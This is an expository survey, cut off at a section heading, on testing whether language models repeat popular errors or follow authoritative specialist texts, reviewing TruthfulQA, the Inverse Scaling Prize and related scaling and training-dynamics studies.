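# Testing language models where specialist texts contradict popular sources

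## What is being tested, and why use specialist texts?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what text comes next. Its developers set billions of internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. Many of those documents repeat popular claims, some of which are false. In specialist fields such as law and pharmacology, a single document, such as a statute or an approved drug label, often determines the right answer, while most web pages that explain the matter to general readers give a different one. Researchers can use such questions to test whether a model gives the common answer or the correct one, and whether larger models give the correct one more or less often than smaller models.

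### How a model picks up what people commonly write

In the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. A model that has been through only this stage is called a base model. The training penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text, averaged over the training text, and it includes no measure of whether that text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the result as a statistical estimate of how likely each piece of text is to occur.

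A small calculation shows the consequence. Suppose training text contains only two answers to some question, and a fraction q of the documents that answer it give the correct one. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, its average loss on the question is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. Take q = 0.2. A model that gives the correct answer 20% of the time has a loss of about 0.50 (in natural logarithms), and a model that gives it 90% of the time has a loss of about 1.86. So training by prediction penalises the more accurate model almost four times as heavily. Giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text is called frequency matching. If a tester records only the most probable answer, a frequency-matching model gives the common answer every time.

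A real model's output depends on more than a count. The wording of a judgment makes some continuations more likely than the wording of a forum post does, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory documents tend to prefer the correct answer. The calculation is therefore best treated as a baseline. Base models can still reproduce factual mistakes in their training text, and Kalai and colleagues list this problem, "garbage in, garbage out", among the causes of error.

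Developers then put the base model through post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. According to the same paper, this reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that transferred internal states between base models and their post-trained versions. Knowledge transferred from the base models almost always still worked, while transfers in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones. Either stage of training may explain why an assistant avoids a popular error, so it is worth testing both the base model and the assistant.

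Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data or computing power. Its clearest effect on factual knowledge is that larger models recall rarer facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put questions from seven levels of obscurity to 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models they fitted

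quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training text), and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The Greek letters α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The two quantities explain 60% of the variation. Because they add together inside the function, extra parameters can make up for scarcity in the training text.

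On contested questions, a larger model is more likely to recall a seldom-copied regulation, but it also recalls more of what other sources say about it. Knowing more also does not make a model more careful. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge across several fields, found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower rates of hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods stated as fact.

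### The terms, with a board game as the example

Hasbro, the publisher of Monopoly, supplies a rule leaflet with the game. In the 2021 leaflet for the British board, the rule for the Free Parking space is "Relax! Nothing happens." In many households, though, taxes and fees go in the middle of the board, and whoever lands on Free Parking collects the money. In March 2014 Hasbro listed this version first among ten popular "house rules". It also published a survey of 1,000 US adults, 68% of whom admitted they had never read the official rules in full.

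The leaflet is the *authoritative text*, the document that settles a question in its field. A games blog that presents the jackpot as the rule is a *popular secondary source*, a widely read page that restates specialist material for a general audience. The authoritative answer is that the player gets nothing, and the popular answer is that the player gets the cash.

*Prevalence* is how often a body of text asserts a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The survey figure does not measure it, since the survey counted people and a model learns from documents. The *support share*, written q as in the calculation above, is the fraction of documents giving the authoritative answer, out of those that take a side. Imagine 200 pages that mention Free Parking, of which 100 merely name the space, 30 give the printed rule and 70 describe the jackpot. Then q is 30 out of 100, or 0.3. (The numbers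 are invented; counting real ones is a problem in its own right.)

An *item* is one test question together with its authoritative answer, its popular answer and the evidence for both. The question must be worded so that the popular answer is wrong. For example, if "What does a player get for landing on Free Parking under the printed rules?" omitted the last four words, the jackpot would be a correct answer in households that play that way. A *control item* comes from the same field, but its popular and authoritative answers agree, as with the 200 that a player collects for passing GO. Control items show whether a model knows the field at all.

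### Three kinds of disagreement

Free Parking is a case of *contradiction*: the popular claim and the authoritative text cannot both be right.

*Omission* is less visible. Under Hasbro's rules, when a player declines to buy an unowned property, the Banker must auction it. A short guide that says only that players may buy the property contains no false sentence, yet many readers would conclude that an unbought property stays with the bank. Hardly any pages might state that conclusion outright, so q could be close to 1 among the few pages that discuss auctions at all. A model that gets this wrong has more likely filled in the missing rule incorrectly than copied a mistake.

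An *outdated statement* was once correct but no longer is. Under Parker Brothers' 1997 US rules for Monopoly, a player who landed on Income Tax could pay either $200 or 10% of their total worth. The US edition replaced this choice with a flat $200 in 2008. Pages that still describe the 10% option are outdated, but so is the 1997 rule sheet, which is still online and looks as official as the newer one. A model that offers the 10% option may therefore be reproducing an authoritative text that has been superseded. British boards already had a flat sum, so a test item about this rule has to specify the country as well as the date.

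A test that pooled the three would mix copying, gap-filling and staleness in one score. Contradictions give the clearest evidence about copying, as long as the authoritative text is current.

### Prevalence and correctness

A model *follows prevalence* if its answers move with q, so that it gives the authoritative answer where most documents do and the popular answer where most documents give that. It *follows correctness* if it gives the authoritative answer even where few documents do. Both phrases describe a pattern in the answers and imply nothing about motives. In their pure forms the patterns look like this:

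| Pattern | Correct on a control item (q = 0.95) | Correct on a contradiction (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | 95% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Always the commoner answer | always | never |
| Following correctness | always | always |

Real models probably fall somewhere in between. A small model that has stored neither answer will guess, and its guesses can resemble any row of the table.

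Most factual tests fall in the left-hand column. The common answer to an ordinary question is usually also the correct one. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the common answer is wrong on three. A model that always gives the correct answer scores 100, and one that always gives the common answer scores 97. That gap is no bigger than the error in a good answer key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used test of short factual questions, are faulty.

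Test builders also have good reason to discard contested cases, which are hard to grade fairly. Each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions had to have a "single, indisputable answer". Two people had to reach that answer independently, with support from at least two different websites. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Some conflicts remained, such as two reputable sites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned the set further in *SimpleQA Verified*. When they reconciled conflicting sources, they cut 1,218 questions to 1,117 and then to 1,073. Some of the 145 discarded questions were merely ambiguous, but they would be the first place to look in a study of popular error.

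Google's FACTS suite goes further in the same direction by requiring that Wikipedia support every answer to its closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives Wikipedia's prevalence in training text as the reason. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but it makes it very likely that the correct answer is also the prevalent one.

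Li's study of obscure facts has a subtler version of the problem. To remove ambiguous questions, he dropped any that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. But a popular falsehood would produce the same pattern if larger models learned it better. The steady rise in his results is therefore weak evidence against *inverse scaling*, a fall in performance on a task as models get larger.

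Drawing questions from authoritative sources helps but is not enough. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes AA-Omniscience as having 6,000 questions derived from academic and industry sources in six domains, including health and law. Popular sources may still agree with the authoritative answer, and where they do, the question works as a control item. Scores on tests like these should rise under both hypotheses. For example, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly and the smaller GPT-4o mini 8.6%, and either pattern could produce that difference.

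A few researchers have tried to test the right-hand column. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote questions designed to draw out *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text, and argued that scaling could make these more frequent. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed models some obviously true and obviously false claims, then had them judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. Accuracy swung suddenly during training instead of rising steadily. Larger models did better across the wider set of tests, but showed the same swings on harder tasks. However, a claim that sounds false may still be asserted often. One of their surprising truths is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and pages that bring the subject up probably get it right, in which case q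 is high.

### What a specialist text settles, and what it leaves open

For general knowledge, an answer is often judged correct because several sources agree on it, as with SimpleQA's rule about two websites. Correctness measured this way is partly a measure of how common the answer is. With a statute in force or a published standard, a researcher can establish the authoritative answer by reading a paragraph, and separately count how many pages repeat or contradict it. The text also has a date, which identifies the version that applies, and a citation, which lets a sceptic check the answer key (the set of answers that a test counts as correct) without trusting whoever wrote the test.

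These advantages have limits, even for Monopoly. Parker Brothers' 1997 rules let the Banker write out more money on ordinary paper if the bank runs out. Hasbro's 2021 leaflet doesn't cover this, so it is unclear whether the old rule still applies. Hasbro also announced in 2014 that it would add the winning house rules to the following year's game guide without changing the official rules, which would put popular answers in the authoritative booklet. Similar problems are more serious in law and medicine. Judges can disagree about what a sentence in a statute means, and a drug label can lag behind the research. A test item is reliable only if it asks for something the text settles. A drug label settles "What maximum dose does the approved label give?" but may not settle "What dose is safe?"

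This question matters most for people who cannot check a model's answers, since those who can find and interpret the relevant regulation have little need of its help. People who cannot are likely to do a quick web search, and if the model has picked up a popular error, the search may well return the same popular pages and seem to confirm it. Lin and colleagues suspected that false answers about law or health are more likely to deceive people than false answers about proverbs or fairy tales. If models become more likely to give the correct answer as they grow, they will increasingly correct such readers' mistakes. If they instead become more likely to give the popular answer, they will repeat the error more fluently, while their scores on most factual tests still rise.

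## What did earlier tests of popular falsehoods find as models grew?

Between 2021 and 2023, most tests found that larger models repeated more common misconceptions than smaller ones. Newer models have reversed that trend on well-known myths, for reasons that are less clear. The early scores are mainly of historical interest because the models tested are far out of date, but how researchers obtained and explained those scores is directly relevant to specialist questions.

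### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions of TruthfulQA themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. They started with questions they expected some people to get wrong, tested these on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and dropped any it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

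An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted, as did a true but irrelevant remark. The researchers separately judged whether an answer was informative, meaning that it helped to answer the question.

The best model score, 58% truthful, came from GPT-3 when it was instructed to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access scored 94%. The gap is wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person, because most of the model's truthful answers were uninformative.

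Within the GPT families, larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was truthful on 26.8% of the questions, while GPT-Neo, a related model with 125 million parameters, was truthful on 43.6%. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest replied only "You smash a mirror," which avoids the superstition but probably doesn't reflect more accurate knowledge.

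The full results let us estimate how much of the fall comes from answers like that one. The last column of this table gives the share of informative answers that were also truthful.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% | 22% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% | 28% |
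| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Among informative answers, the truthful share was about the same in the largest models as in the smallest, but the largest models gave informative answers more often. The smallest GPT-Neo gave truthful but uninformative answers to about 33% of the questions, and GPT-J to about 9%. That drop of about 24 points more than accounts for the 17-point fall in truthfulness.

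The fall still matters, because GPT-J's users would have read many more falsehoods. It gave an informative but false answer to 72% of the questions, against 44% for the smallest model. The smallest model may also have given informative answers mainly to easier questions, in which case the percentages in the last column are not strictly comparable.

A multiple-choice version avoids most of this difficulty, because a model cannot score by changing the subject. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to prepared true and false answers. GPT-J still scored 12% lower than the smallest GPT-Neo, and no model did significantly better than random guessing. The shift towards popular answers in larger models is therefore probably real, but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

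The filtering might have exaggerated the trend too, because it removed questions that the largest GPT-3 got right and kept questions that only smaller models got right. On the 380 unfiltered questions, truthfulness still fell, but not steadily. GPT-3's average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.378 at 350 million parameters to 0.258 at 6.7 billion, then rose slightly to 0.284 at 175 billion.

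To check whether odd phrasing was to blame, the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. For example, GPT-3 answered falsely that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. Larger models did better on these matched questions in every model family. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Both results are indirect evidence that the models were imitating popular errors. The researchers did not count how often each false answer occurs in training text, so TruthfulQA has no support share (q) for its items and cannot show whether models erred more often on more common falsehoods.

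### The Inverse Scaling Prize and the U-shaped curve

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and gave 11 of them the lowest prize, worth $5,000. They awarded none of the higher prizes, partly because few entries showed that the failure would matter in the real world. The paper proposes four causes of inverse scaling, based on the winning tasks and earlier research.

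| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | 4 | The instruction is to end a quotation with "heavy", but the model completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" |
| Imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text | 1 | From "if John has a pet, John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", the model rejects the valid conclusion that John has no pet |
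| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | The question is which of two things a beagle is *not*, and the model picks "dog" |
| Correct worked examples suggest the wrong rule | 2 | After examples in which every good bet won, the model approves of a bad bet that happened to win |

McKenzie and colleagues class TruthfulQA under imitation. Only one of the contest's eleven winners falls in the same category, and it tests a logical fallacy rather than a popular falsehood. The correct answer to every question in it is "Yes", so a model biased towards "No" would get them all wrong. The contest therefore provides little evidence about popular falsehoods. The first cause in the table may matter more for specialist questions, because a model that relies on memorised text could disregard a statute or drug label that the user has supplied.

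Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, then ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on the remaining one, larger models did better.

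Wei and colleagues speculate that this pattern arises because each task contains a distracting easier one. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and get the wrong answer, while large models can ignore it. The same could happen with specialist questions. A small model would have learned neither answer, and a medium-sized one only the popular answer. A large model would have learned both, along with enough context to tell which one the question calls for.

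Performance on a U-shaped curve can end lower than it began. McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks. They also found the opposite curve on a task that requires the model to ignore instructions hidden in a text, where performance first improved and later declined. They thought the outcome was harder to predict for imitation than for tasks with a tempting alternative. A trend across a few model sizes is therefore a poor predictor of how the next larger model will perform.

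### Decline during training

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, examined whether accuracy also declines as a single model trains on more text. They tested the eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell with size and with further training, and it fell faster during training in the larger models.

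All eight Pythia models learned from the same collection of text, so differences in data cannot explain the trend. More training on that text moved the models towards popular misconceptions, as one would expect if they were still learning how common each answer was. But today's models are often much larger than these and train on more text, with trillions of tokens.

A later analysis of public test scores for 63 base models from 16 families, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), suggests that the decline often ends at modest sizes. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as model size increased, then began to rise. The estimated turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. OLMo, an open model from the research institute AI2, scored 31.1% on TruthfulQA at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, although its score on a test of common-sense reasoning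 rose by 13.9 points.

Phi and Qwen3, two families whose developers had selected their training text carefully, showed no fall. That would fit the idea that the mixture of text drives the effect, but Amin could not separate the choice of text from other changes in training. The turning points are also rough estimates, since some families have only three or four models. The 95% confidence interval for Pythia's turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the data barely establish that this family reached a turning point.

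### Sudden swings between checkpoints

Most of these comparisons use one finished copy of each model, but experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that this can mislead. They tested many checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training) from two open model families, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion).

In one test of surprising truths and common misconceptions, the model first sees obvious claims with their labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). It then labels one of 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or one of 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. A model that has learned to label claims by whether they sound true will do badly.

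On a companion test, in which the model must do a sum instead of continuing a run of answers that goes 1, 2, 3, the larger OLMo 3 model's accuracy fell from 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens to 0% after 2.19 trillion, then rose to 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the swings. The same models were stable on ten common datasets, which general noise would also have affected. The swings remained when the researchers measured the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers, so they were not just a result of scoring each answer as right or wrong, which can make a gradual change look abrupt. A single extra training step barely changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, so the swings did not come from instability between steps. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

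Their own explanation is more tentative. They think general and superficial ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In a small follow-up, they continued training one checkpoint on text selected to favour one or the other. Performance on the arithmetic test then settled in the intended direction.

Larger models did better and were more consistent, in that a checkpoint that did well on one dataset was more likely to do well on others. However, larger models had no advantage over smaller ones trained with equal computing power. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the extra computing power usually used to train larger models.

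The truth test is imperfect evidence about popular error, because its labelled examples fit "is it true?" and "does it sound true?" equally well. A model that has learned the facts could still apply the wrong rule. The correct answer may also be the common one, as with the length of a day on Mercury. Even so, the swings matter for any scaling study, because a researcher who tests one checkpoint of each size might test one during a dip and mistake the dip for inverse scaling.

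### Recent scores and the trouble with the test

By January 2025, larger models no longer scored lower on TruthfulQA. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the highest scorers were often the most capable models overall. On a new version with two choices per question, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Several generations of models have come out since.

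Post-training explains only some of the improvement. Base models scored substantially lower than assistants of the same general ability, but recent base models also improved with size. The three researchers were unsure whether base models show the same improvement when they write their own answers, which was the main test in 2021.

The two-choice version was meant to fix a flaw in the old one, which set one correct answer beside several wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other, and since only one option could be right, a test-taker could rule those out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a test-taker using simple tricks of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Models had probably not relied on these tricks much, because nearly all scored higher on the two-choice version, where the tricks do not work.

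The new version also contains clues to which answer is true. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of its false ones. Without seeing the question, a simple statistical classifier using only six features of style, such as length and hedging, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026, although those models had a different task, answering the questions. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and largely preserved the ranking of 14 open models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. A specialist test could easily have the same flaw, because corrections of popular errors so often begin with "No".

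Critics have also found problems with the answer key. Lin and colleagues originally estimated that careful readers would disagree with 2–6% of their judgements, and they revised 43 questions. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. Turner checked 256 questions and found 19 with no clear time frame, including one about when the most recent pandemic occurred. For *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), researchers audited 150 of the test's questions and found that some options meant to be different had the same meaning. They replaced 10 questions and chose new options for 7 more.

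Marking can also add errors. In *TriEval* (2026), the model Claude Haiku correctly answered that CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but the test marked the answer wrong because it was a sentence instead of a single letter. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends letting models answer freely and having another model compare their answers with a reference answer. This method significantly changed the rankings of several models. Small differences between high TruthfulQA scores may therefore have little to do with truthfulness.

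Inverse scaling still appears in other tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, between 3.9% and 11.3% of the items in each benchmark, on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. However, selecting problems because large models do worse on them guarantees some gap, and the problems covered areas such as mathematics and reading comprehension, not popular myths. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer about simple counting questions with irrelevant puzzles mixed in, while OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect. This looks more like distraction than imitation of a common error.

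### From general myths to specialist errors

TruthfulQA includes questions about law and finance, but its reference answers often rely on popular secondary sources. One question is which relative you are not allowed to marry in California. GPT-3 answered a first cousin, which is wrong. The reference answer is parents, children or siblings, and its cited source is Wikipedia's article on cousin marriage, not the state's Family Code. The reference answers may well be right on most such questions, but if an encyclopedia and a statute disagreed, a model that followed the statute could be marked wrong.

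Well-known myths are unusual among falsehoods because people have taken the trouble to correct them. TruthfulQA, for example, cites Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions for its answer about cracking your knuckles. A model that gets this right may have seen the correction many times. An error about a filing deadline or a maximum dose might be on no such list, with only the authoritative text and a few professional pages to contradict it.

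A high score on general myths is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle specialist ones. Lin and colleagues made the same point in 2021 and added that a low score is more informative, because a model that repeats familiar superstitions does not reliably avoid falsehoods, and there is little reason to expect it to do better in pharmacology.

The U-shaped curve may be the more useful result for specialist questions. Li's study found that models need to be larger to recall rarer facts. If that holds for corrections too, a model would learn a widespread specialist error at a fairly small size and the seldom-repeated correction only at a much larger one. The low point of the curve would then come at a larger model size than it does for general myths, and accuracy on drug labels could still be falling at sizes where accuracy on TruthfulQA had already recovered. None of these experiments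 tests that prediction, and it could easily be wrong. If something besides frequency helps a model to recognise the correct answer, the dip on specialist questions might be shallow or absent.

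## How could a model learn the right answer from mostly wrong text?

A language model with the lowest possible training loss would repeat a popular error as often as its training text does, if nothing else in the text distinguished the error from the right answer. In practice, the text often contains clues. Errors may vary while the right answer stays the same, false claims may appear near other false claims, and some kinds of writers are more accurate than others. Experiments suggest that models can use all of these clues, but they may help least with errors on specialist topics.

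### Why an ideal predictor copies frequencies

In the earlier two-answer calculation, the loss was smallest when p, the probability a model gives the authoritative answer, equalled the support share q. The reason is that the loss changes with p at the rate

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p)

This rate is negative when p is below q, so raising p lowers the loss and training pushes p up. When p is above q, training pushes it down, so p settles only at q. The same reasoning applies to more than two answers, and the probability of each one settles at its share of the documents.

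A model predicts each word from the text before it, so the probability it gives the right answer depends on how common that answer is in documents that begin similarly. Imagine 100 pages that answer a specialist question, of which 20 are right. Ten of the pages are formal, and 8 of those are right. The other 90 are casual, and 12 of those are right. A predictor that ignores style gives the right answer a probability of 20% on every page, for an average loss of about 0.50. One that uses style gives it 80% after a formal opening and 13% after a casual one, which lowers the average loss to about 0.40. Training therefore rewards the model for learning the difference, even though nobody has labelled any page as reliable. The model is still matching frequencies, but separately for each kind of page. Its answer to a user therefore depends on which kind of page the user's question resembles.

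In real models, the probability of an answer depends only loosely on how often the training text supports it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that trained existing models further on invented biographies, varying how often the text linked a person to an institution. In all nine training runs, more frequent links made the corresponding answer more probable, but the effect was about ten times stronger in a Ministral model than in a Llama model.

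Assistants' answers depart much further from the frequency of words in text. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 released models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." On average, the most common answer in each category made up 63% of all answers. It would have made up 12% if words had been sampled in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary text. In the open models whose developers had published intermediate versions, most of this shift occurred during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. All the answers were valid, so the result doesn't show whether assistants favor true answers over false ones, but it suggests that frequency matching is a better starting assumption for base models than for assistants.

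### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Konstantin Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* examined the structure of the errors. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random slip, which might give 2x + 11 for 3(2x + 5) − 4x instead of the correct 2x + 15. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which would give 2x + 5.

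Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with every error that the program generating the text could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(errorᵢ))

Each problem appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that matches these frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take. This is the null score, which would show no preference for right or wrong answers.

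The usual method compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which overstates the model's preference for correct answers. Suppose an error can take ten forms, and a model can solve the problem but has otherwise learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and each error 0.05. Compared with one error, the correct solution's share of the probability is 0.50/0.55, or 91%. Compared with all ten, its share is 50%, the correct result for a model with no preference between right and wrong solutions.

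| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This is a real but modest preference, and comparing the correct solution with a single error would have made the preference look three times as large. The smaller models' lower scores don't show that they preferred errors, because small models also give probability to solutions that never appeared in training. When the training text for a related set of problems contained no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1%, while the largest gave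 it 99.7%.

No model favoured correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule. The scores fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. The same was true of Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov had made consistent substitutions, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed a false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

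The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict which error will appear. In a further experiment, Krestnikov scored the correct answer against about 17 possible wrong ones per problem and varied the method of choosing which wrong answer appeared in the training text. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was 54.9% in a model with 474 million parameters. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, a pattern a model can learn, the share fell to 43.4%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. When the choice depended on two or three digits, and so was harder to learn, the share was about 49%.

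The fall below 50% is hard to interpret. The correct answer still scored 65% against the error that the training text used, so the model had not switched to the false system. It may just have been less sure of the arithmetic. The two training texts also did not contain the same problems.

A model can also give correct solutions more weight than their share of the training text when they are in the minority. With two random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 33.3%, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it 44.9%. With four errors, the figures were 20% and 36.1%. Each result comes from two training runs, and the advantage is smaller, but still present, when only solutions of equal length are compared. The errors in this experiment varied, so even with four errors for every correct solution, a particular error was usually no more common than the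 correct solution. A popular error about a specialist topic is a harder case, because most of the wrong pages give the same wrong answer.

Krestnikov originally expected compression to explain the preference. A model can store one correct rule in less space than thousands of unrelated mistakes, so it might learn the rule rather than the mistakes. Two experiments meant to confirm this failed to do so. Using two false rules instead of one raised accuracy on pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at 48%. Complicating a single false rule, so that a model had to store up to 64 constants to apply it, did not raise the share either. A simple false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution was an exception to the main finding. It lost to the correct solution at every size, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

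Another result suggests that a model can favor the correct answer over a consistent error when the error conflicts with something else it has learned. When Krestnikov tied the solutions to checks in other kinds of problem, an 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution to the consistent false one in 60.5% of pairs, up from 51.4%. This is weaker evidence than the main results because it lacks the full share calculation. All of the experiments also used models far smaller than today's, mostly on school mathematics, where a model can work out the right answer in a way that it can't work out a filing deadline.

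### False claims that appear together

Nearby statements may also help a model to recognise a wrong answer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first falsehood can therefore predict the second more accurately, which lowers its training loss.

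They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled mentions of events. Of about 71,000 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, roughly twice as high. The rate of certain-false mentions also varied between articles 23% more than chance would predict. However, the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a true statement such as "The strike did not take place" can still count as certain-false. The figures are at best indirect evidence that false claims cluster, and they come from journalism, where outright falsehoods are probably rarer than on the wider web.

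Their toy model shows how clustering could lead a model to keep track of truth. Each training example has four parts, which are a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ (the Greek letter rho), both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Once a model has memorised the correct attributes, it can check the first one and use the result to predict the second. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the example is true reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

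H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This saving is largest when half of the examples are true, and zero when all of them are.

Small models trained with ρ = 0.99 learned this in two phases. They memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of examples. A simple classifier could not use a model's internal states to distinguish correct first attributes from false ones until after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the models became less likely to predict the correct second attribute after a false first one. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, it was 4.55 times less likely to complete the next sentence correctly than after true ones.

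In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. If most documents give a popular but wrong answer, a model that worked this way would treat that answer as true and the authoritative one as false. It could avoid this only by relying on other statements on the same pages, which would help only if the pages with the authoritative answer were noticeably more accurate about other things.

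### Learning which sources to believe

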